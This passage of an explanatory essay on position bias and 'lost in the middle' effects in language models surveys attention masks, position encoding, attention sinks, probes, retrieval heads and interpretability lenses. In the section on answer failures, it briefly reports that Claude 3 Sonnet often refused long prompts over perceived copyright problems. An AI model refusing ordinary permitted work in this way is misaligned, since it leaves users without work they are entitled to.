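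Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured this mixing at each layer of ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They used the measurements to predict how much each position in a 256-token text influences the model's next token. They then compared the prediction with the actual influence, which they estimated from how sensitive the next-token probability is to small changes in each input token. The mismatch is the average distance, as a fraction of the text's length, that influence would have to move to turn the prediction into the measurement. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, it was 0.62 when the prediction used attention alone, 0.60 when it used equal averaging and 0.09 when it used the measured mixing. When they rescaled the attention part of six models, influence shifted towards the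 start or the end as predicted in all 24 comparisons.

This is good evidence that the mask and the residual stream have opposing effects in real models. But Herasimchyk and colleagues measured influence on the next token of ordinary text, and they leave the link to question-answering accuracy for future work. Chowdhury adds that the mixing strengths in their theory come from trained models, so the theory can't separate the effects of structure from those of training.

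Chowdhury tested an untrained 24-layer Qwen2, with random weights, on 2,048 tokens of input. Each position's influence on the final vector followed a U-shaped curve, high at the start and end of the input and low in the middle. The most influential positions had about 100 times the influence of the least influential. Untrained GPT-2 models had a similar profile. In the pretrained Qwen2 the ratio was about 1,000, so ordinary training had increased the difference. Chowdhury calls the effect "a structural inevitability", but also states that training might overcome it and that influence in this sense does not directly measure retrieval.

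Huan and Yuan (2026) make a more cautious claim in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*. In their analysis, the mask can amplify early positions and the residual stream can preserve an existing advantage at the end, but neither effect alone guarantees a U-shaped curve. The curve appears only under further conditions on how strong the two effects are and how they interact.

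This theory also doesn't fully explain the experiments on accuracy. In the example, the residual stream lifts token 4 from 0.06 to 0.39 but token 3 only from 0.15 to 0.16, which leaves token 3 with the lowest share. Similarly, in Chowdhury's equations for long inputs, only the very last token stands out, and influence among the others still falls from start to end. In *Lost in the Middle* the prompt ended with the question, so the last token belonged to the question, not to the twentieth passage. The residual stream alone therefore can't explain why models did better on the last passage than on the tenth. Something else has to extend the last token's advantage to the tokens before it. Chowdhury found that the advantage covered the last 10 to 15 per cent of the tokens in the pretrained Qwen2, and attributes this spread to training.

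### Turning queries and keys

Position encoding is one way for nearby text to gain an advantage. Rotary position encoding, which most recent open models use, splits each query and key into pairs of numbers. It treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. When a head multiplies a query with a key, what counts is the angle between their arrows, and this depends on how far apart the two tokens are. For one pair of numbers,

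score = r × cos(θd − φ)

Here d is the distance between the tokens, θ is the angle the arrow turns per token, r is the product of the two arrows' lengths, and φ is the angle between them before they turn.

For a slow pair with θ = 0.0001 radians per token, r = 10 and φ = 0, a key 1,000 tokens back scores 9.95, and an identical key 10,000 tokens back scores 5.40. After softmax, the nearer token gets about 94 times as much weight. Other pairs turn much faster, so they help to distinguish neighbouring tokens but don't favour nearer text across long distances.

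Rotary encoding allows a preference for nearby text but does not require it. If φ is 0.5 instead of 0, the same pair scores highest at a distance of 5,000 tokens. φ depends on the query and key matrices, which are learned in training. Wu and colleagues derive a steady decline with distance, but they assume that φ is close to zero and that the arrows turn by no more than half a circle over the whole input. In an untrained network the arrows point in random directions, so turning them makes no difference on average. This is why Chowdhury found almost the same U-shape with and without rotary encoding.

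A simpler scheme, ALiBi, subtracts an amount m from the score for every token of distance, so every head favours nearby text from the start. Even then, the preference doesn't simply carry over to the network as a whole. Wu and colleagues show that, in a network without a residual stream, influence after t layers is greatest at a distance of roughly

t / (e^m − 1)

With m = 0.1, the peak is about 228 tokens back in a model with 24 layers and about 456 in one with 48. Each layer favours the nearest tokens, but each additional layer lets information travel a little further back, and there are more routes to distant tokens than to near ones.

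Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi (2026), in *Kinetic theory for Transformers and the lost-in-the-middle phenomenon*, combined the causal mask with an ALiBi-like preference for nearby tokens and proved that retrieval accuracy in a toy model is U-shaped across positions. Each token is a point on a circle, and each layer moves it towards the tokens before it, with nearer ones pulling harder. Retrieval succeeds if the last token ends up close to where a chosen earlier token began. If the network isn't too deep, the chance of success is higher for tokens at either end and has a single lowest point in between. The last tokens' advantage in this model comes from the distance preference, not from a residual stream. However, position adds only a small correction to chance-level accuracy, and that correction is inversely proportional to the number of tokens. The proof therefore offers a reason for the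 shape of the curve in *Lost in the Middle*, but not for a dip as large as 22 points in a prompt of 3,000 tokens.

There is some direct evidence that position encoding causes recency in trained models. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) studied models that label a text after seeing a few labelled examples, and whose answers depend too much on the most recent ones. Reducing the position term in the heads that compare the text with the examples made accuracy vary less with the order of the examples, in both Llama and GPT-J and on all five datasets. Accuracy still varied, so position encoding in those heads was only part of the cause.

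Distance may also explain Veseli and colleagues' observation that the start loses its advantage as the context window fills up. Chowdhury's formula for the mask depends only on how far through the input a token is, so it gives page one the same advantage in a short file as in a long one, but a penalty for distance grows as the file gets longer. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by changing the encoding in the same models.

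### Attention with nowhere to go

Many trained models have heads that put most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call this an attention sink. The usual explanation is that a head's weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the text matches the query, and the first token is a convenient place to put the unneeded weight because every position can attend to it. If the first token scores 8 and a thousand others score 0, the first gets about 75 per cent of the weight. If its value vector is also small, the head adds very little to the residual stream.

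A large attention weight on the start of a text is therefore poor evidence that a model uses the information there. In the handover file, the attention sink would be on the first token, perhaps the word "Handover", and would not directly help the model use a sentence about keys further down page one.

Wu and colleagues connect sinks with the mask, which makes the first token the only one whose information can reach every other token, directly or through tokens in between. They cite experiments by Gu and colleagues in which each token could attend to only a fixed number of tokens before it. Sinks still formed on the first token of the whole text, rather than on the first token within each of these limited spans. When all the tokens in a prefix could attend to one another, sinks formed on all of them. Sinks also became weaker when researchers replaced softmax with a function that can give a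 weight of exactly zero, as one would expect if sinks absorb attention that is not needed elsewhere.

### What the training task rewards

The positions a transformer favours depend on its training task as well as its structure. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to find the label of one item among eight. When the answer was equally likely to be in any of the eight places, the networks favoured early items, and deeper networks did so more strongly. None showed a U-shape. Networks with position encoding did show one when they were trained on data in which the answer was always first or last. Without position encoding, networks with a causal mask learned to favour the start but not the end.

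Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) propose that the U-shape results from a mixture of demands on memory during training. They borrowed two tasks from experiments on human memory. In free recall, the model sees a list of 64 random nouns and has to reproduce all of them in any order, so every position matters equally. In the running span task, it has to reproduce only the last one to seven nouns, so the final noun is needed in every trial and the seventh from the end in only one trial out of seven.

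GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B were trained from random weights on 100,000 lists. After training on free recall alone, all three models recalled nearly every word. They showed primacy only in the order of recall, tending to start with the first words of the list. Training on the running span task produced recency. When each trial required both tasks, the two GPT-2 models' recall of the full list became U-shaped. Llama still recalled almost everything, but now tended to begin from either end of the list.

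The results were similar when the models had to fill in missing symbols in a sequence, a task closer to ordinary language-model training. Accuracy was close to its maximum when the gaps were spread evenly through the sequence or were mostly at the end. When the task combined these two patterns of gaps, accuracy was U-shaped across positions, clearly in the GPT-2 models and slightly in Llama.

Equal demand for all positions doesn't by itself favour the start, so Salvatore and colleagues also trained two other kinds of network on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads from left to right and lacks a transformer's attention sinks, showed strong primacy. T5, whose encoder can read the list in both directions, did not, and was about equally likely to start recall at any position. Reading in one direction therefore seems to create a preference for the start even when all positions are in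 equal demand. This fits a 2023 result in which the accuracy of Flan-UL2, another encoder-decoder model, barely varied with position on short inputs.

They then disrupted the attention layers in which at least one head gave the first token an average weight above 0.8. Free recall got worse across the whole list, most of all at the first word, while running span barely changed. In the combined task, the GPT-2 models lost their U-shape. This suggests that sinks help retrieve from the whole list, and don't merely absorb spare attention. But the intervention affected whole layers, which may do other things that matter for free recall but not for running span.

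People who memorise a list of words also tend to remember the first and last ones best. Psychologists have argued that both effects can be sensible, because recent information is more likely to be useful again and starting from the beginning can be a good strategy for recalling an entire list. Salvatore and colleagues likewise interpret the models' behaviour as an adaptation to the demands of the task. The curves for people and models look alike but may have different causes. A person has to recall the words after the list has gone, whereas the model can attend to the list each time it produces a word.

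The experiments show that a mixture of demands is enough to produce a U-shape in small models. They don't show that the U-shape arises the same way in large models, because nobody has measured how often ordinary training text requires information from each distance. It is plausible that the next word usually depends on recent words and sometimes on the opening of a document, where the topic and instructions tend to be.

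### Layers that can't read the whole file

The explanation so far has assumed full attention, in which every layer can attend to every earlier token and gives each one a weight above zero, however small. Alibaba's Qwen3 models of 2025 work this way. But the computation needed to compare every token with every other grows with the square of the input's length, so many developers now restrict which tokens some layers can attend to.

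In sliding-window attention, a layer reads only a fixed number of recent tokens and gives the rest zero weight. Suppose the fuse-box sentence is 10,000 tokens before the question and the window is 1,024 tokens. If every layer had this window, information from the sentence would need at least ten layers to reach the question, because each layer could move it forward by at most 1,023 positions. The tokens in between come before the question, so they would have to pass the information on without any sign that it was worth keeping. Wu and colleagues prove that influence still shifts towards the first token in such a network, but more slowly.

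Developers usually add some layers with full attention so that the model doesn't have to rely on this relay. Google's Gemma 3 (2025) has five sliding-window layers for each full one, with a window of 1,024 tokens in its larger versions. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models (2025) alternate between full attention and a 128-token window. The gpt-oss models also add a learned term to the denominator of the softmax, which lets a head give little weight to every token, reducing the need for a sink.

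DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) uses sparse attention, in which a small scoring component compares each new token with all the earlier ones and picks 2,048 of them, the only ones the main attention reads. A sentence on page twenty can be selected as easily as one on page forty if its tokens score well. If they don't, the main attention in that layer can't read the sentence, even though it is in the prompt.

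In these models, the sliding-window layers can read only recent tokens, such as the last page of a long document but not page twenty. Dehaene and Naccache's claim could still hold for the whole network if enough layers have full attention. Developers of closed models such as Claude generally don't publish this part of the design, so outsiders can't check it.

### What training can change

Before training starts, designers fix the mask, the formula for position encoding, the size of any window and whether there is a residual stream. Training determines the attention scores, the strength of the mixing at each layer and the angles between queries and keys. Most of the evidence suggests that training can adjust these enough to flatten the curve, at least on some tasks.

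The free-recall models, for example, had a causal mask and a residual stream and still recalled nearly all of the 64 words. Further training on long texts also reduced the dip in the Mistral and Hunyuan models described earlier. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 performed almost equally well at all positions. Qwen3-30B did so in English, but its performance varied with position in Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. Since the network is the same in every language, its structure alone can't explain the difference. Training data is an obvious possible explanation, though the same text can also take up more tokens in one language than in another.

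Chowdhury found that training leaves the middle of the context with a thousand times less influence than the edges, yet accuracy can be flat across positions. This is probably because Chowdhury measured average influence over ordinary text, where most of the middle has no bearing on the next token. A question about the fuse box changes the attention scores, and in a single head, a score advantage of 6.9 offsets a thousandfold disadvantage, since exp(6.9) is about 1,000. This comparison is rough because influence builds up over many layers. But in the heads that Gao and colleagues measured, the passage with the answer led neutral filler by at least that much, and led related passages by far less. A built-in disadvantage for the middle might therefore have no effect on accuracy in a simple lookup but still matter when the context contains related passages, which is roughly the pattern in the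 experiments.

Chowdhury gives a reason to expect that ordinary training alone won't remove the disadvantage. Training changes each weight according to how much a small change in it would alter the error, and positions with little influence on the output contribute little to those changes. After 100 steps of training a new Qwen2, the middle had become relatively weaker. A hundred steps is a tiny fraction of normal training, but the fully trained Qwen2 had the same problem. If this is right, developers may have to train models on tasks that require using the middle of the input.

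The causal mask does not determine which end of a text a trained model will favour. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) examined eight pretrained models before any training for document search. The encoder models, which have no causal mask, slightly favoured the start of a text, and the decoder models, which have one, favoured the end. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the mask were the dominant influence.

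## Is the overlooked information lost, or held and not used?

A model that gets the fuse-box question wrong may have failed at any of three stages. In an encoding failure, the vectors it computed at the sentence on page twenty don't hold the fact in a form that later positions can use. In a retrieval failure, the vectors hold the fact in usable form, but attention doesn't carry it to the positions where the model writes its answer. In an answer failure, the fact reaches those positions, but the model still writes something else.

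After an encoding failure, the information is lost to the model even though the text is still in the prompt. After a retrieval failure or an answer failure, the model holds the information and doesn't use it. (The next section asks what kind of holding this is.)

A model with full attention and a complete key-value cache retains the words themselves even when encoding fails. Its first layer computes keys and values directly from the token embeddings, so it stores "blue" and "cupboard" in nearly the same form on any page. An encoding failure can only lose information that later layers have to work out, such as the link between the cupboard and the fuse box.

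The wrong answer may be the same in all three cases, but the failures should look different inside the network:

| Failure | Vectors at the fuse-box sentence | Vectors where the answer begins | Giving the sentence more attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Fact missing or unusable | Fact missing | Doesn't help |
| Retrieval | Fact usable | Fact missing | Can restore the answer |
| Answer | Fact usable | Fact present | Helps little or not at all |

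Some errors look like failures to answer rather than failures to retrieve the fact. *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) found that Claude 3 Sonnet often refused long prompts because of perceived copyright problems, and that DBRX, an open model, often summarised the text instead of answering the question. But a model that refuses may not have retrieved the fact either, so telling the two failures apart requires examining the model's internal states.

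### What a probe can read

The usual tool for reading a vector is a linear probe. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether the vector at some position encodes the colour of the cupboard. She runs the model on thousands of files in which the cupboard is blue, green or red, and saves the vector x at that position in one layer. For each colour c, she then fits a list of weights w_c and a constant b_c so that the score

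w_c · x + b_c

is highest for the right colour, where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. If the probe also names the right colour in files that she didn't use for fitting, the vector carries information about the colour.

A probe can recover information from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. For example, suppose a vector of two numbers is (3, 1) when the cupboard is blue and (3, −1) when it is green. A probe with weights (0, 1) gets 1 for blue and −1 for green, so it identifies the colour without error. But if everything later in the network applies the weights (1, 0) to the vector, the result is 3 in both cases, and the colour can't affect the answer. The probe succeeds because the experimenter knew the right answers and searched for weights that would find them, while the model's own matrices may extract something else.

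A failed probe is inconclusive too, because the fact may be stored at another position or in a form that a linear formula can't read. To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, an experimenter has to change it inside the network and see whether the output changes.

### Decoding where the answer is

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, used probes on the two tasks from *Lost in the Middle*. They gave Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B either 100 pairs of random identifiers or 30 passages, with the target at one of eleven positions. The probes' task was to predict the target's position from the vector at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began to answer.

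With the identifiers, a probe on at least one layer could always do this almost perfectly, even when the model gave a wrong value or said that the key wasn't in the list. With the passages, the best probe was also right more often than the model at every position. Lu and colleagues call this "know but don't tell".

The name overstates the result, because the probe identified the target's position but not its content. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model might have the location and still fail to turn it into an answer. The probe's accuracy and the model's aren't directly comparable either, because a probe guessing at random among eleven positions would be right about 9 per cent of the time, whereas the model has to write out a 36-character identifier.

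Still, the result rules out some explanations of the errors on identifiers. Identifying the matching pair requires comparing the key with the list, so if the last token's vector reveals that pair's position, the network must have made the comparison. The pair's key was therefore encoded well enough to find. The errors probably arose between locating the pair and copying out its value.

The probes located targets in the middle at later layers than targets elsewhere. Across prompts with up to 50 passages, the model's answers were less accurate for positions where probe accuracy peaked at a later layer. This makes sense if a model has to locate a passage before it can retrieve the details, because locating it late leaves fewer layers for retrieval. But this is a correlation, and some other disadvantage of the middle could cause both the delay and the errors. The study didn't test whether making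 the model locate the target earlier would improve its answers.

One result in the appendix looks more like an answer failure. Lu and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to intermediate layers of Llama-3-8B to see which token the model would have written if it had stopped there. When the target was the last of 30 passages, the score of the right answer's first token rose far more in the middle layers than it did for targets in other positions, but it was the lowest of any position after the final layer.

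### The heads that copy

If a model has to copy a fact out of its context, some attention heads must do the copying. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, a different team from the one that analysed the causal mask, looked for them with needle tests. Each time the model wrote a token of its answer, they checked which position in the input each head attended to most. If that position was in the needle and held the same token that the model was writing, they counted the token as copied by that head. The score is

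retrieval score = needle tokens that the head copied / all tokens in the needle

so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. The researchers averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model, with inputs of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and needles at ten depths.

In models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, only about 3 to 6 per cent of attention heads scored above 0.1, and roughly half or more scored zero. Wu and colleagues call the high scorers retrieval heads. When they switched off the 50 highest-scoring heads, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 per cent, while switching off other heads at random lowered scores much less. In one example, the needle was the statement that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. Without its retrieval heads, the model recommended the Golden Gate Bridge, even though the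 needle was still in the prompt.

The errors that models made with all their heads working are more relevant to neglect. Wu and colleagues report that when a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token of the input, the attention sink. When it gave only part of the needle, the heads had missed the rest, and when it returned the wrong passage, the heads were active in the wrong place. We would expect these patterns if retrieval had failed, but poor encoding could also contribute, because a head may pass over a sentence whose keys are poor.

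The score also counts only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that it can miss heads that retrieve by meaning, for example when a model paraphrases a passage or reasons from it. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), which aims to use retrieval heads to improve long-context models, still describes detecting them in terms of copying.

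### One trait in two formats

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, combined probes with interventions and found information that a model holds but uses only for some questions. After the model reads "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", the vectors at Bob's sentence encode both that he is cool and that the person before him was tall. Bogdan and Lindsey asked whether the model uses this copy of Alice's trait.

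The researchers began with 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or ambition, without naming it. They took the vectors at the full stops from layer 45 of the 64 in Qwen3-32B and trained a probe on them to name the trait of every character introduced so far. The probe consisted of several linear classifiers and a routing component that learned which classifier to use for each character at each position. If a model stores every trait in the same format wherever it appears, one classifier should be enough.

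One classifier got 29.7 per cent of the traits right, where guessing would get about 7. Accuracy rose to 47.0 per cent with two classifiers and 56.3 with four. One classifier specialised in the character being described and another in the character just before. Their weights were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11), so the formats representing the two characters' traits occupy different directions in the vector. The formats also differ in which traits they represent as similar (r = 0.34 between the two patterns of similarity). The current character's trait could be decoded almost perfectly, and the previous character's with high accuracy. The traits of characters further back were much harder to decode, except the first character's, which remained decodable deep into the text.

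Bogdan and Lindsey next changed the stored vectors and observed the model's answers, using lists of six characters with a short sentence about each. In three of the four experiments, they used patching, which means running the model on a second, slightly different prompt and copying the vectors from one part of it into the original run. For example, the original prompt describes Alice as funny and nobody as tall, while the second describes Alice as tall. Copying only the vectors at Bob's sentence produces a run in which the vectors at Alice's own tokens encode that she is funny, while those at Bob's tokens encode that the person before him is tall.

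In the fourth experiment, on conflicting traits, they instead took a direction that stood for "the previous character has the opposite trait" and added it to the vectors at one character's trait word. Each experiment had 200 trials.

| Question to the model | Changing the character's own tokens | Changing the next character's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Changes the answer | Changes the answer |
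| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | No clear effect | Changes the answer |
| Is anyone tall? | Changes the answer | Virtually no effect |
| What is the tall one called? | Changes the answer | No effect |

The third row is the most informative. In the patched run, the copy on Bob's tokens was the only sign of a tall person in the list, and the model still didn't report one. The copy came from an ordinary run of the same model, so it wasn't damaged or in an unusual form. The model doesn't use information in that format to answer this question, although it does to answer questions about neighbours. A probe would have detected the information, but couldn't have shown which questions the model could use it to answer.

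In ordinary use this doesn't hurt the model's performance, because it can read Alice's trait from her own tokens. So Bogdan and Lindsey looked for sentences that force two facts onto one token, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Here the token "food" has to represent both that Alice prepares it and that Bob consumes it. On 400 two-choice questions about such sentences, Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and much larger open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, regularly answered incorrectly. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly answered correctly even with the combined sentences, but the experiment doesn't show how.

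These results are the clearest case so far of a language model holding information that one process can use and another can't. They also show that even when a fact can be decoded from a model, the decoded copy may not be the one needed to answer the question. They don't demonstrate positional neglect, since the lists are only a few lines long. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

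### Correcting attention in place

If the model holds a fact in usable form but attention fails to bring it to the answer, correcting the attention alone should produce the right answer. In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) tried this correction on two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Tulu, which had to answer questions from 10 or 20 passages.

Both ends of the list received more attention than the middle, even after the researchers shuffled the passages. Yet a passage in tenth place received more attention when it contained the answer than when it didn't. The researchers therefore treated attention as a sum:

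attention to a passage = its relevance + the bias of its place + noise

They measured the bias by putting the same dummy passage in each position in turn, then subtracted the attention it got from the attention the real passage got there. For example, if the first passage gets 8 units of attention and the tenth gets 5, but a dummy would get 7 and 2 in those positions, subtraction leaves 1 unit for the first passage and 3 for the tenth, so the tenth now looks more relevant.

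Correcting the attention made it much better at identifying the right passage. When that passage was in the middle of 20, Vicuna's raw attention ranked it among the top three in 21 per cent of cases, not much better than the 15 per cent expected by chance. The corrected attention did so in 68 per cent.

Hsieh and colleagues then changed the attention weights in the last 16 of the model's 32 layers while it was answering, so that each passage received attention according to its corrected score. They did not change the model's parameters. The table gives the percentage accuracy with 20 passages before and after the correction. One set of questions consists of the real searches used in *Lost in the Middle*, and the other is about people invented for the test.

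| Model and questions | Answer in 1st | 10th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, real searches | 71.9 → 66.4 | 47.3 → 56.2 | 50.7 → 51.8 |
| Tulu, real searches | 56.9 → 57.2 | 35.3 → 43.1 | 46.6 → 61.5 |
| Vicuna, fictional people | 53.7 → 57.8 | 43.6 → 51.2 | 60.2 → 68.8 |
| Tulu, fictional people | 80.4 → 82.2 | 60.3 → 75.2 | 95.8 → 96.1 |

Accuracy for the middle positions improved by 8 to 15 points in every row. The correction contains no information about the answer, because it comes from a dummy passage and the model's own attention. The prompt and the output of the first 16 layers were also the same as in the failed run. So where a wrong answer about a fictional person became right, the fact must already have been in the stored vectors, in a form the rest of the network could use, and the original error was a failure to retrieve it.

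The use of fictional people matters to this argument because, with real searches, a model that attends less to misleading passages might answer from its weights.

The rescue was only partial, though. On fictional people, Tulu had scored 35 points lower when the information was in the middle than when it was at the end, and it regained 15 of those points. The remaining errors could come from any of the three failures, or from a crude correction. When Vicuna answered real searches, its scores evened out partly because it did worse on information at the start. The prompts also put the question both before and after the passages. The stored vectors might be less usable if the question came only at the end.

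Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias*, found that when moving the target made a model fail, the error often began at a single token, such as an "M" where the answer needed a "W". Correcting that token by hand was enough for the model to complete the answer correctly. This again suggests that the information was not lost. But a correct first token is a strong hint, and a model might complete a well-known name from its weights, so the test would be most convincing with random identifiers.

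### Moving the passage or retraining the model

Another method leaves the model's attention as it is and moves the important passages to where it is strongest. *Attention Basin* (Yi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; published at ACL 2026) does this with AttnRank, which uses about 400 sample prompts to measure once how much attention a model gives to each position in a list of documents. For each new question, it then puts the document that a search system ranks highest in the position with the most attention, the next one in the second-best position, and so on.

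The experiments used five documents per question and ten models of up to 13 billion parameters. Ordering the documents using measured attention raised average accuracy from 42.6 per cent in random order to 44.7 on one set of questions that combine several facts, and from 32.8 to 34.7 on another. Simply putting the best document last, without measuring attention, achieved most of the second gain, reaching 34.5. As in the experiments by Cuconasu and colleagues, reordering real search results has little effect on average accuracy.

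Yi and colleagues also found that the U-shape in attention disappeared when they removed punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]". The preference in these models therefore seems to depend on recognising a list of separate documents, as well as on a token's position in the input.

Reordering passages can help much more than correcting attention in place when one passage has the answer and the others are irrelevant. Hsieh and colleagues compared their method, which corrects attention without moving the passages, with attention sorting, which repeatedly reorders them by the raw attention they receive. When the model Tulu answered questions about fictional people, with the answer in the tenth of 20 passages, sorting raised accuracy from 60.3 to 93.5 per cent, while correcting attention raised it to 75.2 per cent.

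The larger rescue is nevertheless weaker evidence that the model held the fact. Moving a passage also changes its stored vectors, and the new ones may be better than the old, so the model could answer correctly after the move without having held the fact before it. Sorting does show that the passage's original vectors drew enough attention, over a few rounds, to move it to a good position, but not that they contained a usable answer.

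Correcting attention can have the same weakness if it changes what gets stored. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) studied models that compress a whole document into one vector for a search engine. That vector reflected the first article in a document much better than later ones. Spreading attention evenly while the model computed the vector made the later articles easier to find, without retraining. But the correction produces a new vector, so it doesn't show that the old one held the missing content, and a search engine that has only the old vector can't go back to the text. Hsieh and colleagues' result is stronger evidence that the information was held, because the corrected layers read from vectors that the failed run had already produced.

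Retraining is weaker evidence for the same reason. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to respond to a passage in any position as it had when the passage came first. On real searches with 20 passages, the gap between its best and worst positions shrank from almost 12 points to under 3. This result is more even than the one Hsieh and colleagues achieved with real searches. But training changes both the matrices that write the stored vectors and those that read them, so the retrained model may have learned to find what it had always stored or to store what it had left out. Wang and colleagues report a clear gain from only 250 training examples, which makes it more plausible that most of what the model needed was already there. An experimenter could test this by letting the retrained model read the vectors that the original model had stored. If it still answered correctly, the original model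 must have held the fact.

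## Is text in the context like a present thought or like a stored memory?

Correcting a model's attention can restore the right answer, so a model sometimes holds a sentence without using it. A person can hold something by thinking of it now or by having it stored in memory, like the name of a street they used to live on.

The letting agent might give the model the handover file, ask for a polite letter about the deposit, and then ask where the fuse box is. While the model writes the letter, the fuse-box sentence sits in its context with no visible effect. There are at least four views of the sentence's status during that time. It could be occurrent, an active part of every step, because the attention formula gives every readable token some weight. It could be dispositional, a record that does nothing until a suitable question arrives. It could be preconscious, a term from the neuroscience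 of perception for information that is strong enough to reach the workspace but lacks attention. Or it could have no fixed status, being active at the steps that attend to it and stored at the rest.

Seeing which contents are active at a given step helps us decide whether text in the context is more like a present thought or a stored memory. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a method that shows some of these contents.

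### Reading what a model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer and position affects the final-layer vectors at that position and, through attention, at later ones. For small changes the effect is close to linear, so a matrix called the Jacobian can describe it. Each entry is the rate at which one number in a final vector changes as one number in the earlier vector changes.

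A Jacobian from a single text would mix the model's general readiness to mention a concept with the particular use it makes of that concept in that text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged the matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts. With J as the average for a layer, the reading of a residual-stream vector h is

softmax(U · norm(J h))

where norm rescales the vector and U is the unembedding matrix. The result ranks the whole vocabulary by how strongly h, on average across contexts, disposes the model to say each word now or later.

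Each word's score is a weighted sum of the entries of h. Suppose h is (2, 1), and the weights are (3, −1) for "spider" and (1, 2) for "ant". Leaving out the rescaling, "spider" scores 6 − 1 = 5 and "ant" scores 2 + 2 = 4, so "spider" ranks higher. A word's weights are also a direction in the residual stream, so a researcher can use them to add the concept, remove it, or swap it for another.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" and left the rest of each vector unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

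The J-space is the part of a vector that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can combine to form. It never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations. The rest includes grammar, bookkeeping and much else, so the lens doesn't list everything that is active. A concept missing from the J-space may still be active elsewhere in the vector.

### What swaps and removals changed

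The J-space matters far more for some tasks than its small size suggests. The table shows three kinds of swap in Sonnet 4.5. In the naming task, the model chooses an item, such as a sport, and then names it. A swap succeeds if the new item is among the model's five most likely outputs. In the other two tasks, the answer that fits the new concept must be the most likely output. The two-step questions are like the one about the spider. The last row applies the same swap, for example France for China, to prompts about a country's capital, language and continent.

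| Task | What the researchers swapped | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an item | Lens directions | 88% |
| Naming an item | J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% |
| Naming an item | The rest of that vector | 5% |
| Two-step questions | J-space part of the concept's vector | 61% |
| Two-step questions | The rest of that vector | 28% |
| Two-step questions | The rest, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |
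| One concept, many questions | Lens directions | 76 of 192 |

The 76 successes rose to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The swap failed more often where the lens had shown the original concept only weakly, as with number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match any single token. The lens can only identify concepts that have a one-token name, and it lists them without showing how they fit together. For example, a reading of "cupboard", "blue" and "fuse" wouldn't show which is behind which.

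Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten most active lens directions at every position in a band of layers. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and the model's translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller, unmodified Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice exams, grammar judgements and SQuAD, a test in which the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage.

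Answering where the fuse box is, with the file in the context, is the same kind of task as SQuAD. The SQuAD result suggests that a model can look up a stated fact with most of its J-space deleted. But the researchers spared any direction whose word was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid deleting the answer itself. An answer like "cupboard" could therefore have passed through the J-space on its way to the output and survived the deletion, so the result doesn't show that looking up a fact bypasses the J-space.

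### Six words out of eighty

About 25 lens directions are active at a typical position, but many concern the same idea. To find out how many separate things the J-space can contain, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and checked at every comma which words were in the lens's top 25. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared at any comma across all the workspace layers combined, and only one or two appeared in any single layer. The number stayed flat as the list grew, because older words dropped out.

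When the words in the list all came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 were present in the J-space after the model had read only the first few. The J-space seems to have contained the idea of animals rather than a record of the list. When the list changed to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

What the model is asked to do also affects what enters the J-space. In one experiment, the model read the same passage after one of two requests. When asked to continue the text, it broke the line at about the right width, and the lens showed no numbers. When asked how long the line was, it answered 46, and numbers appeared at 20 positions. Exchanging the forties for the sixties in the J-space changed the answer to 65 but didn't move the line break. The pattern was the same across eleven passages. The model clearly represented the line's length in both conditions, but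 the length entered the J-space only when the model had to report it or reason from it.

### Everything active at once

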